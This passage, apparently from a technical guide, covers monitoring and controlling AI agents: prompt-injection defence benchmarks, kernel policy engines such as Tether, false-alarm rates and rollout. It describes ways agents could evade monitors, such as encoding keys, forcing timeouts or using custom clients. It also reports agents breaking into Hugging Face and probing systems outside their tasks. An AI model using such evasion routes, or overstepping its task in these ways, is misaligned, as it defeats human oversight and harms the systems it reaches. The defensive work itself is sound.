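Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo and two related benchmarks. AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, and in AutoDojo the attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. They used GPT-4.1 as the second decision-maker.

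| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Kairos | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with Kairos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 47.0% and 2.7% | 82.7% and 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% and 1.7% | 53.3% and 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% and 8.8% | 66.7% and 65.3% |

Deferral made the agents much more useful. When Kairos refused every uncertain AgentDojo action instead of deferring it, agents completed only 42.7% of the tasks, and the attack rate barely changed. In runs without an attack, the policy released 83% of actions by itself. The second model rejected one legitimate action in those runs, and its calls increased token use by 17.7%.

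Waiting interfered more with long tasks. On AgentDyn, the share of tasks that agents completed while under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often depended on changes that Kairos was still holding. On AutoDojo, the successful attacks mostly involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

These scores measure Kairos's decisions, not its virtual machine. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that passed the name and arguments of each tool call to the policy. The policy also listed which tools were reversible. A real microVM boundary exposes only file operations and network requests, which makes it harder to tell what an action is for. The researchers measured the boundary's overhead separately and found that it added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request,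 which is little compared with a model's response time.

Kairos also tracks data by looking for matching text. An agent can evade this check by encoding a key before sending it, although a request to an unfamiliar destination would still need a separate decision.

### Effects that staging can't undo

A copy-on-write layer can restore a file, but it can't undo a message, a payment or a change to a remote system once the request has left the machine. The outcome then depends on someone else. A gateway can hold the request before it leaves, but this only delays the action.

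A stand-in reply is of limited use when the agent needs information from the real one. If the agent sends a notification, a reply of "sent" may be enough for it to continue. But a payment service usually returns a transaction number, which the agent may need to put in an invoice. Kairos has to settle the payment before anything based on the stand-in reply leaves the machine.

A database can cause the same problem even on the agent's own machine. When a staged command sends a deletion to a database server that is already running, the server makes the change outside the copy-on-write layer. Tether doesn't yet interpret database queries, so Sistla and colleagues use a stricter policy that blocks connections to database services.

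Some remote actions have a compensating action. A shop can ask for a mistaken payment back, and an employee can send a correction to an email. Neither restores the earlier situation, since the payee may refuse to return the money and the email's recipient has already read the first message. It's often better to give the agent a tool that stops one step before the final action, such as one that saves a draft email or opens a pull request.

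Staging also can't undo the disclosure of data to the model. Kairos always releases traffic to the model's provider, so a password that the agent reads can reach the provider even if Kairos later discards every file change. The team has to deny access to files containing such data in advance.

### Telling the agent why

An LSM hook normally returns a bare error such as "operation not permitted". An agent may mistake this for an ordinary file permissions problem and try `sudo` or another path. ActPlane can also send the agent a reason through the harness, such as "Run `go test ./...` before committing."

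Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of these reasons in their test with 190 sequences of agent actions. They ran the same kernel engine with and without explanations:

| Result | With a reason | With a bare error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations detected, of 114 | 88 | 86 |
| Detected violations that ended in compliance | 86 (97.7%) | 27 (31.4%) |
| Compliant sequences wrongly interrupted, of 76 | 18 | 1 |

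Detection was almost the same, so the difference in compliance came from what the agent did afterwards. When given a reason, the agent usually ran the tests or chose a permitted directory.

The last row is harder to interpret. Overly broad rules caused almost all of the 18 interruptions, but the researchers don't explain why there was only one when the agent received a bare error. Some ActPlane rules only notify the agent, and these have no effect without a message. If many of the 38 rules only notify, removing the explanations would have removed both correct and mistaken interventions. The experiment would then make giving a reason for an actual denial look more useful than it is.

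The result also comes from agents that were not trying to evade the rules. An explanation can help a hostile agent by showing which part of its action triggered the denial. If the message names `git commit`, for example, the agent could try a different Git program. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a custom client would avoid a rule that matches the command's name. Other rules could still detect the client's file and network operations.

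Withholding the reason for a denial gives limited protection, because a hostile agent can learn much of the rule by trying variations. Tether and Kairos are both designed for an attacker who already knows the policy. If a rule works only while it is secret, the team should probably replace it.

A reasonable compromise is for the denial message to explain how to comply without revealing how the monitor detects a violation. "This commit needs a passing test run" is enough for a cooperative agent. An agent that tries to upload a private key needs only a refusal and an incident number, while the analyst's record contains the full rule. The message should also omit text that an attacker could have written, such as a file name, because the model will read the message as input.

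After a refusal, Kairos sends the agent a notice that the action didn't happen and that the rest of the user's request still stands. The agent needs the notice because Kairos can restore the files but can't remove the stand-in reply from the model's context. On AgentDojo, agents under attack completed 69.5% of their tasks with Kairos and 59.8% without it. Hempel and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the notice, because agents that follow an injection often abandon the original task.

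### When the monitor fails

When a monitor stops working, it can allow actions (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed). Kairos fails closed when its second model is unavailable or gives an answer the software can't read. Sistla and colleagues counted runs that timed out as allowed in their benchmark. This is a fair way to score a test, but in production an agent could exploit the same rule by making a command slow enough to time out.

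Some products pause enforcement on purpose. According to Datadog's *variables and actions*, the company's agent temporarily stops killing a program or container that it has already killed too many times, which prevents an endless cycle of restarts and kills. But an AI agent that keeps retrying a forbidden program could trigger the pause, and its next attempt might then succeed. Customers can turn the pause off. For AI agents, suspending the session after several kills would be safer.

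Failing closed is easiest at a gateway that holds the credentials, because the agent has no credentials if the gateway is down. In the kernel, a program that refuses everything could lock administrators out of the machine, so the refusal should apply only to the agent's process tree. The team also has to decide how to handle partial failures. If the table of labels is full, for example, a new file may have no label, and treating it as public would permit an upload that the policy forbids.

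### Choosing a response

Human approval fails closed if the system treats a lack of response as a refusal, but it takes people's time. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, says that requiring approval for every action in production made agents nearly useless during incidents. He recommends letting approved read-only queries run automatically, checking reversible changes more closely, and requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions. This is one vendor's experience, but the reasoning is sound because reviewers who get a hundred routine requests a day will probably read an important one less carefully.

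Staging can make each review easier because the reviewer can examine the changed files and pending requests instead of guessing what a script will do. An approval should cover only the exact change shown to the reviewer and work only once. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for one version of a script and run another.

The table applies Assaraf's principle and adds a default for when the monitor fails:

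| Can the team undo it? | Possible harm | Example | Normal response | Human approval | If the monitor fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing to undo | Low | Read a source file | Record | No | Allow |
| Easily | Low | Edit a file that git tracks | Record, and warn if it breaks a project rule | No | Allow |
| With some work | High | Change a production server's settings | Stage the change and check it | If the policy can't decide | Deny |
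| No | Low | Post a comment on an internal ticket | Check the destination and limit the number | Only above the limit | Hold until the monitor recovers |
| No | High | Pay a supplier or delete the only backup | Hold the request | Every time | Deny |
| No | High, with no need for access | Read a private key | Deny before the operation | Not offered | Deny |

The same command can belong in different rows. `rm report.txt` is easy to undo if git has the current version, but not if the agent has just written the only copy. A rule that matches `rm` can't distinguish these cases, so the policy engine needs to check whether a copy exists before it selects a response.

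## Rolling out the rules and handling false alarms

Even a rule that seems sensible can block hundreds of harmless sessions on its first day, so it's safer to introduce each rule in stages and measure at every stage how often it would have been wrong.

| Step | What the team does | What must be true before it starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Lists every agent with its account, credentials, tools and owner | Somebody has the authority to make other teams answer |
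| Record only | Logs actions and refuses nothing | Each agent has its own account, and the sensors have passed the tests for gaps |
| Replay | Runs draft rules over past sessions | The records cover normal work, including rare jobs such as a release, and contain the fields the rules need |
| Ask | Holds matching actions for a person | The draft rule catches staged attacks, and people will have time to read the questions |
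| Block | Refuses matching actions | Reviewers have found few false alarms, developers can get an exception quickly, and the team has practised switching the rule off |

The inventory should include the permissions developers have already given their agents, because these can bypass a new rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users let their agent run any command beginning with `python`, which in practice means any script.

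Many policy engines can evaluate a rule without enforcing it, often called shadow mode. AWS offers this for a whole AgentCore policy engine or for one new policy while the others keep enforcing. Both settings enforce by default, so a team that wants shadow mode has to change them before it connects the engine. PayPal uses shadow mode for new spending limits at the gateway its developers use to reach language models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the gateway can't evaluate a spending rule, it only logs the error in shadow mode but refuses the request once the rule is in force. A team should therefore count evaluation errors in shadow mode as requests that would be wrongly blocked under enforcement.

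Shadow mode can reveal a bad rule quickly. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for signs of fabricated text in an agent's output. On its first production run, a rule against repeated boilerplate fired on star ratings, which about ten sources legitimately write in the same form. The false alarm would have recurred every day, but the developers corrected the rule that same day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. This is encouraging about false alarms, but it isn't evidence of how well the monitor detects harm unless something harmful happened in those 26 days.

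Replaying old sessions is faster than waiting for new ones, and the team can repeat it after every change to a rule. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking new policies against a representative sample of past sessions. It also warns that policies which seem reasonable individually can interrupt most useful work when combined. If ten rules each wrongly stop 1% of sessions, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop

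1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

of sessions. The team should therefore replay the whole rule set, not just the new rule. Past sessions rarely contain many attacks, so it also has to stage some in a test container. A replay can't show how an agent would have responded to a denial, because the recorded agent never received one.

### What people's answers are worth

Once a rule triggers permission prompts, users' answers may be a poor way to count its false alarms, because people often approve dangerous commands too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

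The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic reviewer as the alternative. Even so, the decline during a session is a good reason to ask for approval rarely. It also makes a user's approval weak evidence that an action was harmless, so an analyst should examine a sample of the approved actions before a rule starts blocking.

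The analyst's review can be biased too. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes Nous, a monitor that ran in shadow mode beside an older rule-based system for more than 11 days and 30,204 calls. Nous flagged 157 calls that the older system had allowed, and would have blocked four legitimate ones. The developers then let it block actions. But the developer who reviewed the calls knew what Nous had decided in each case. A reviewer who didn't know would have provided better evidence. There may also have been more than four false alarms, since a harmless call that both systems blocked wouldn't appear as a disagreement.

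### Who owns a rule, and how an exception ends

Every rule needs an owner responsible for both the harm it should prevent and its false alarms. The owner is usually whoever owns the data or service at risk, while the security team runs the policy engine. At PayPal, platform administrators and business-unit administrators each write rules within their own area, and the control system supports approvals, scheduled start times and pilot groups. If a policy update fails to load, the gateway keeps the last working version. Each logged decision should include the policy version so an analyst can reproduce it after the rules change.

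An exception should be as narrow as the false alarm that prompted it, and it should expire without anyone having to remember it. Suppose a rule protects `/etc/passwd`, but the build agent must install a database package that creates a user account. In Cedar, a permit rule can't override a forbid rule, so the exception has to go inside the prohibition:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"editFile",
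  resource == File::"/etc/passwd"
)
unless {
  principal == Agent::"build-agent" &&
  context.started_by == "/usr/bin/apt-get" &&
  context.now < datetime("2026-12-15")
};
```

The prohibition applies to the build agent again from 15 December. As with the order data for refunds, the schema must require the time and the name of the starting program, because a missing value could otherwise disable the prohibition.

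The rule's owner should approve the exception, since the agent's owner has an interest in getting it. A reminder a week before the exception expires gives both owners time to find another solution. If they keep renewing the same exception, the rule probably needs to change.

### Tether's replay test

Sistla and colleagues ran the most detailed published replay of this kind for Tether, their system that stages each command and checks its effects. They used recorded trajectories from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. Each trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions on one task. The agent did only its assigned task in the harmless trajectories, but also pursued a hidden side task, such as stealing data, in the harmful ones.

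The researchers rebuilt each environment and reran the recorded commands. All tasks shared the same 24 rules, while the file labels and permitted hosts came from each task's description. For comparison, they tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second language model reviews actions in place of the user. They tested it with its default instructions and then with Tether's policy added.

| Result | Tether | Auto Mode, default | Auto Mode with the policy |
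| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MonitoringBenchHonest: harmful blocked, of 199 | 199 | 173 | 164 |
| MonitoringBenchHonest: harmless blocked, of 218 | 5 | 77 | 32 |
| LinuxArena: harmful blocked, of 145 | 145 | 142 | 143 |
| LinuxArena: harmless blocked, of 1,372 | 69 | 78 | 23 |
| Recall on both | 100% | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| False-positive rate on both | 4.7% | 9.7% | 3.5% |

Tether blocked all 344 harmful trajectories and 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones. Its advantage over Auto Mode comes mostly from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two attacks and blocked a third as many harmless trajectories as Tether. A team doing ordinary software engineering could therefore reasonably prefer either result.

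The two monitors also made different kinds of mistakes. By default, Auto Mode often blocked file edits that the task description explicitly allowed. Adding the policy reduced these false alarms, but the model then applied the list of permitted hosts inconsistently. With or without the policy, it missed attacks hidden inside scripts. Its answer for the same trajectory could also change between runs, so a single replay measures its error rate less precisely than Tether's.

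The selection of trajectories favoured Tether. Sistla and colleagues excluded those that needed outside services they couldn't simulate and those they couldn't replay to the end. They then kept only trajectories in which every action ran in the foreground and had effects that Tether can model, which left out background processes, database queries and attacks that no system-level rule can judge. Tether's 100% recall therefore applies only to the kinds of attack in the benchmarks that it can handle.

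Sistla and colleagues also wrote the policy themselves, with help from a language model. They tested each draft on benchmark trajectories and revised it until it met their security goals without blocking too much harmless work. They don't describe holding out any trajectories for the final test, so the false-positive rate could easily be higher on tasks they didn't use for the revisions.

Tether could still miss some attacks of this kind despite its perfect score on 344 cases. If it missed a share *m* of them, and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − *m*)³⁴⁴. That chance is 5% when *m* is about 0.9%, so the result doesn't rule out a miss rate that high. However, the cases weren't independent, since the MonitoringBenchHonest attacks came from only four side tasks and LinuxArena has 81. If each of these 85 side tasks counted as one case, the same calculation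 would allow a miss rate of about 3.5%.

### Why Tether blocked 74 harmless trajectories

| Cause | Trajectories | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent edited a protected path, though the task hadn't asked for it | 50 | Allow the package manager's edits, and ask about others |
| The agent contacted a host that the task hadn't declared | 7 | Add the host to the list, or ask |
| A command opened files marked secret or sensitive, often during a broad search | 17 | Keep these files out of directories that agents search |

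Some of the 50 edits came from installing packages, and others from an agent testing whether it had permission to edit a file. Sistla and colleagues argue that Tether was right to flag these edits and the undeclared hosts, and suggest that it could ask instead of refusing. If we accept this, only the 17 broad reads were mistakes by the monitor, which is 1.1% of the harmless trajectories. That figure is fair for judging whether Tether applied its policy correctly, but 4.7% is better for planning a roll-out, because a developer whose installation fails loses the same amount of time whether or not the flag was correct.

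Grouping false alarms by cause can save a team a lot of work. One exception for package installations might remove dozens of them, whereas an analyst who handled them one at a time could investigate the same installation every day. An exception can't easily fix the false alarms from broad reads, because they come from over-labelling.

### How many alarms are real

A false-positive rate of 4.7% may sound low, but its effect depends on how rare attacks are. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' theorem to work this out for intrusion detectors in 2000. The useful figure is precision, the share of alarms that are real:

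precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. Suppose a large company has 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate is then 0.01%. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 4.7%, the monitor blocks all 10 harmful sessions and about 4,700 of the 99,990 harmless ones:

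10 ÷ (10 + 4,700) ≈ 0.2%

Only about one block in 470 is correct. The table shows the same calculation for the other results and for a hypothetical monitor with lower recall but far fewer false alarms.

| Monitor | Harmful sessions blocked per day | Harmless sessions blocked per day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | 10 | 4,700 | 0.2% |
| Auto Mode, default | 9.2 | 9,700 | 0.09% |
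| Auto Mode with the policy | 8.9 | 3,500 | 0.25% |
| Imaginary: recall 70%, false-positive rate 0.01% | 7 | 10 | 41% |

Precision alone is a poor way to choose a monitor. Compared with Tether, Auto Mode with the policy would interrupt 1,200 fewer harmless sessions a day but miss about one more attack a day, which could do more harm than all the interruptions. The imaginary monitor would be much easier to staff, but it would miss three attacks a day.

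Axelsson's example had 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of alarms would be real. Reducing recall to 70% would lower that share only to about 58%, but keeping perfect recall and raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 would lower it to 2%. When attacks are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate.

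Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms if half of them were false. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, and had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this. The threshold may differ for security analysts, but few people would keep reading alarms carefully if only one in 470 was real.

### Errors per action and per session

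Published error rates use different units, and this can make a monitor look far better or worse than it is. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000, and a session has 200 actions. If the errors are independent, the share of sessions with at least one false block is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

To keep the share of 200-action sessions with a false alarm at 1%, the monitor could make only about one error in 20,000 actions. Nous had four known false blocks in 30,204 calls, a rate of about 0.013% per call, or about 2.6% of 200-call sessions.

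Auto Mode's false-positive rate has been measured both per action and per trajectory. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, while Tether's developers measured 9.7% on whole trajectories. At 0.4% per action, about 55% of 200-action sessions would have at least one false block if errors were independent. In practice, the share can be much lower. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that at the software company Gusto, roughly 10% of session transcripts included a denial, correct or not. Shorter sessions could explain much of the difference, and errors may also cluster in a few sessions.

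The disruption each false block causes also matters. Auto Mode lets the agent try another approach after a denial, so Anthropic estimates that a false block usually leads to one retry. If each block ended the session, the same 0.4% rate would be much more disruptive. A team should measure false blocks per action to improve a rule, per session to estimate the disruption, and per day to plan staffing.

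### Staffing and severity

If an analyst needs ten minutes to review each block, 4,700 false blocks a day would take 783 hours, or about 98 people working eight-hour shifts. Two analysts could review 96 a day, so the alerts they receive have to come from fewer than 0.1% of sessions, even if the monitor blocks actions in many more.

Commercial monitoring can produce even more detections. Techzine reports that Codenotary, which sells a monitor for agents, observes more than three million agent interactions a day across its customers and flags about 7% of them, or roughly 210,000. These detections include excessive retries and high token use, and Techzine doesn't report how many were harmful.

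A sandbox and an automatic reviewer can remove most of the questions before they reach anyone. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed by a second model | 720 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The agent found a safer way to continue after the other four denials. At these rates, if a company's agents took a million actions a day, people would have to answer 300 questions a day instead of 72,000. The rates depend heavily on the sandbox's settings. The questions also go to the agents' users, who may be less suspicious than security analysts.

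Severity levels can decide which blocks become alerts. For the kinds of events in Tether's test, they might look like this:

| Severity | Example | Who examines it, and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | An agent tries to upload a private key to an unlisted host | The analyst on call, immediately |
| High | An agent edits `/etc/passwd` outside a package installation | An analyst, the same day |
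| Medium | An agent contacts an undeclared host without sensitive data | The agent's owner, during the session |
| Low | A broad search opens a protected file, and nothing leaves the machine | The rule's owner, as a weekly count |

Repeated denials should raise the severity. Auto Mode hands control back to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, the chance of three given actions all being falsely blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. But retries often resemble the original action, so one mistaken rule can falsely block all three.

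### Which rules may block unattended

A rule with low precision can still be worth enforcing if its false blocks do little harm. In the example with 4,700 false blocks, blocking is worthwhile if a correct block prevents, on average, more than 470 times the harm of a false one. If a false block takes five minutes of a developer's time, the threshold is about 39 hours of work. A leaked customer database would clearly exceed that, but an untidy commit wouldn't. A rule may also be good enough to block actions but not to send every block to an analyst, because each false block would then take up the analyst's time too.

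Rules are best suited to blocking actions without human review when they prevent severe or irreversible harm, use facts that the agent can't supply itself, and leave the agent a legitimate way to finish the task. A rule against uploading private keys meets all three conditions. Anthropic's Auto Mode blocks agents from sending secrets to outsiders, and users can't override the block within that mode. According to Vorwerck, engineers at the self-driving technology company Nuro forbid recursive deletion outright. An engineer at Gusto still checks each call by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure, and a manager at the health company Garner Health requires approval before an agent messages another person.

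A team needs about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to support a claim that a rule's false-positive rate is at most one in 10,000, by the same reasoning as for Tether's 344 cases. The large company in the example has that many sessions in a few hours, but a team with 500 a week would need more than a year. The smaller team would also have fewer false blocks to handle, about 24 a week at Tether's rate, so it can start blocking with weaker evidence if people can get exceptions quickly.

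Teams have to keep measuring after a rule starts blocking, because a new model or a new kind of project can change the error rate. Trębacz and colleagues track how often agents request review, how often the reviewer refuses, how much delay it adds, which commands it flags most, and how often users override it. If overrides rise sharply after a model upgrade, the rule's owner can switch the rule from blocking back to asking while an analyst examines the new cases. For a rule that protects private keys, it would be safer to keep blocking in the meantime.

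## What monitoring shows about an agent that adapts

An adaptive agent changes its approach in response to denials, errors or signs that someone is observing it. A good monitor can record those changes in detail, and a policy engine can limit the resulting harm. But neither can establish what the agent was trying to achieve, or how it would behave under different rules. A long log with no violations can therefore make an agent look more trustworthy than the evidence justifies.

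### What a complete record establishes

Suppose an agent is fixing the login bug and the sensors lose no events. The agent tries to fetch a library from an unlisted server, and the kernel refuses the connection. In simplified form, the record might continue like this:

```
11:20:04  connect  mirror.example      denied
11:20:31  connect  packages.internal   allowed
11:21:10  openat   src/login.py        for writing
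11:21:10  write    src/login.py        1,204 bytes
11:23:45  execve   git commit
```

An analyst can establish from this which programs ran, which file changed, which servers the agent contacted and in what order. The order is useful evidence of adaptation, because it shows that the agent switched servers 27 seconds after the refusal. Other facts are missing, however complete the record is:

| Subject | What the record establishes | What it leaves open |
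| --- | --- | --- |
| The change of server | The agent used an approved server after the refusal | Whether it would have kept trying if it had expected no alarm |
| The edit | A process started by the agent wrote 1,204 bytes to the login code | Whether the new code is safe |
| The session as a whole | The agent committed no violation while the rule was in force | What it would do without the rule, or with a different task |

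An agent's behaviour can differ greatly between settings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI replaced the lighter prompts used in research with its production harness and system prompt. A log from one setting would therefore have been a very poor guide to behaviour in the other.

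More sessions help only if they include the conditions that matter. Suppose an agent misbehaves only in a situation that arises in one session out of 10,000. The chance that 1,000 sessions don't include it is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

so 1,000 clean sessions would be weak evidence. If the situation never arises while the team is testing, even a million clean sessions would reveal nothing about it.

### Two agents with the same trace

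There is a simple argument for why better rules can't close the gap about motive. A monitor computes its verdict from the trace, which is everything it has observed:

verdict = M(trace)

M's only input is the trace, so it returns the same verdict for any two agents that produce the same trace, even if their aims differ.

Two agents with different motives can both produce the login record above. One switches to the approved server because the rule requires it. The other wants to weaken the login code later and follows the rule for now to avoid attention. A policy engine that permits one session must permit the other. A language model that reviews the trace can speculate about motives, but it has no basis for distinguishing the two agents. Even if its answers vary between runs, it is equally likely to flag either one. Its recall on such pairs therefore equals its false-positive rate, as it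 would for a signature applied to two identical requests.

A team can add sensors and might then be able to tell the two agents apart from a longer trace, especially if it includes the reasoning that many models write before they act. This is a good reason to collect more evidence, but the team still couldn't use the trace to distinguish agents whose recorded actions and written reasoning are both the same. Tests that repeat a step with altered input to find out what caused a tool call have the same limit, since two agents with different aims could respond to the altered input in the same way.

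Once a harmful agent does harm, its trace often differs from a harmless agent's. If the agent tries to upload a private key, for example, a rule can stop it. But its earlier sessions give no warning, so the rule has to work on the first attempt. Some harm also leaves a trace that looks just like good work.

### Limits that hold for any motive

The most practical reply to the same-trace argument is that a company doesn't need to know an agent's motive to limit what it can do. If the kernel blocks an agent from reaching an outside server, it does so whether the agent is confused or hostile. Ariel Assaraf of Coralogix makes this case in Help Net Security, arguing that companies can hold agents accountable without access to a model's internal reasoning, as long as they have reliable records of its inputs, permissions, actions and their consequences.

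Assaraf's company tests its controls by trying to reach the same forbidden outcome through several routes. A control passes only if the attempt has no outside effect and the block leaves a full record. This is a better test for an adaptive agent than trying one forbidden command, because it checks the outcome rather than one way of reaching it.

Tether is the policy engine that stages each command before making its changes permanent. Sistla and colleagues wrote its policy in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs, and proved seven statements about the policy. One is that an agent that starts without Secret data can never receive any. Another is that an agent can't gain administrator privileges after it has read sensitive or untrusted data.

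The proofs use induction. For the statement about Secret data, the steps are roughly these:

1. Assume that the agent's context contains no Secret data at the start.
2. Show that if the context contains none before an action, no action that the policy allows can add any.
3. Conclude that no sequence of allowed actions can add any, however long it is.

The second step has to cover every type of action in Tether's model, so the conclusion also applies to sequences that an agent finds through trial and error. A language model wrote the proofs, but Lean checks each step and should reject a mistaken proof.

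This result is much stronger than a test on a few hundred sessions, but it covers only Tether's model of actions such as "copy" and "upload". Tether still has to translate real system calls into those actions correctly. To check the translation, Sistla and colleagues generated random sequences of file operations for which they knew the right decision, carried out each operation with a randomly chosen command, and compared Tether's decision and labels with the expected ones. The proofs also depend on a sound kernel, and LinuxInsider reports that leading models have escaped from containers in controlled tests.

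In a red-team test, Sistla and colleagues also told an agent to get past Tether. The agent ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, in a simple fake environment. In five of its ten tasks, it tried to send a confidential file to an outside server, and in the other five it tried to change protected files. Each task allowed up to 15 rounds, and each round ended after 30 executed steps or 20 denials.

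The attacks exposed faults in Tether's tracing, which the developers repaired. Over three versions, the attacks' success rate fell from 40% to zero, which is good evidence that the repairs worked. Sistla and colleagues point out that a fault in a fixed program has a definite cause that developers can remove, whereas a change to a language model's prompt may fail on a similar attack.

The final score is less informative about new attacks. Zero successes in ten independent tasks is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 26%, by the same calculation as for Tether's replay test. The developers also seem to have measured the improvement on the same kind of tasks that revealed the faults.

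More importantly, the test included only actions Tether can model. A second language model checked each proposed command, and the researchers discarded any outside that scope and asked the agent to try again. This is a fair test of the part of Tether they had built, but in real use nobody discards those commands, so the zero doesn't apply to an agent that can choose any kind of action.

### Semantic attacks

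Limits on effects fail when the harmful effect is one the policy has to allow. In a semantic attack, the harm lies in the meaning of permitted content. Suppose a developer asks an agent to lock an account after 10 failed logins. One of these lines does so, and the other lets an attacker guess 99 passwords:

```
MAX_ATTEMPTS = 10
MAX_ATTEMPTS = 99
```

Both lines have the same length, so the kernel can record the same file, process and number of bytes written for either. A content hash would show that the two files differ, but not which one is right. An agent that misread the ticket could make the same edit and do the same damage.

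A rule forbidding the agent from editing the login code would prevent the bad edit, but it would also prevent the task. Sistla and colleagues think no formal monitor can prevent purely semantic attacks without also stopping useful work. The same problem can arise outside coding, for example if a support agent sends a customer the wrong refund terms through the approved email tool, or a reporting agent leaves a loss out of a summary.

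Teams can turn some of these harms into checks. A test could try eleven wrong passwords and confirm that the account locks, and a policy could block commits until that test passes. Somebody has to think of the test in advance, and the agent must not be able to edit it. A person or another model has to read the content to catch changes that nobody anticipated. Sistla and colleagues suggest pairing Tether with a trusted language model that classifies content, but the guarantee then holds only if the model classifies the content correctly.

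**How common they are.** The best available measurement comes from the two benchmarks in Tether's replay test, where Sistla and colleagues also examined trajectories that Tether can't fully model:

| Share of trajectories | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need a reader who understands the content | 28.2% | 22.1% |
| Use background processes or databases, which Tether can intercept but not yet interpret | 36.3% | 71.5% |

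The percentages apparently refer to the trajectories that the researchers could replay but left out of the main test. However, the wording is ambiguous, and the second row may be a share of only the non-semantic trajectories. The figures therefore can't be converted into a share of all attacks. They do suggest that semantic cases are common enough to matter in realistic programming work.

The second row is more encouraging because Tether can already block these operations or prompt a person about them. The figures measure how much Tether can intercept but don't show how often it should, since either response would also interrupt legitimate database work.

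### Why behavioural baselines drift

Anomaly detection seems useful for monitoring adaptive agents because it needs no list of forbidden actions, but its baseline of normal behaviour can become wrong even if nobody has attacked the agent. Normal behaviour depends on the model, the harness, the task and the agent's skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts that the agent loads for a particular kind of work. A change to any of these can change how the agent normally behaves.

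Suppose an agent reads an average of 40 files per session, with a standard deviation of 10, and the monitor raises an alert above 70. If the counts follow a normal distribution, about one harmless session in 740 crosses that line. The team then installs a new model:

| Model | Average files read | Harmless sessions above 70 | Session with 40 extra files read to steal data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
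| Old | 40 | 0.13% | About 80 files, so usually an alert |
| New and more thorough | 65 | 31% | About 105 files, so almost always an alert |
| New and more efficient | 20 | Almost none | About 60 files, so usually no alert |

The thorough model causes so many false alarms that someone will notice the problem on the first day. The efficient model is more dangerous because the alerts stop, which looks like an improvement.

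Skills can cause similar changes. If a new skill for testing web pages starts a browser, the agent may launch dozens of processes and contact servers it never used before. All of this may be legitimate, even though it is new to the monitor.

OpenAI's records of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident show that tasks and training can strongly influence behaviour too. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. During part of one training run, the model increasingly probed systems outside its task. A baseline from easy tasks, short sessions or an early version of the model would therefore have been misleading.

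If the monitor automatically recalculates its baseline average every week, the baseline adjusts to the new model, but it also adjusts to an agent whose behaviour slowly gets worse, which can hide the decline. Separate baselines for each combination of conditions are more precise but need much more data. Three model versions, ten skills and twenty kinds of task make 600 combinations, so 12,000 sessions would provide an average of only 20 for each.

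A reasonable approach is to record the versions of the model, harness and skills with every session and to treat a change in any of them as a new deployment. Assaraf says in Help Net Security that Coralogix measures whether the same facts lead to different actions across model versions. A team could do this by running the old and new versions on the same tasks in a test environment before the switch. Fixed limits on files and destinations should stay in force throughout, because they don't depend on the agent's past behavior.

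### Who noticed what in the 2026 incidents

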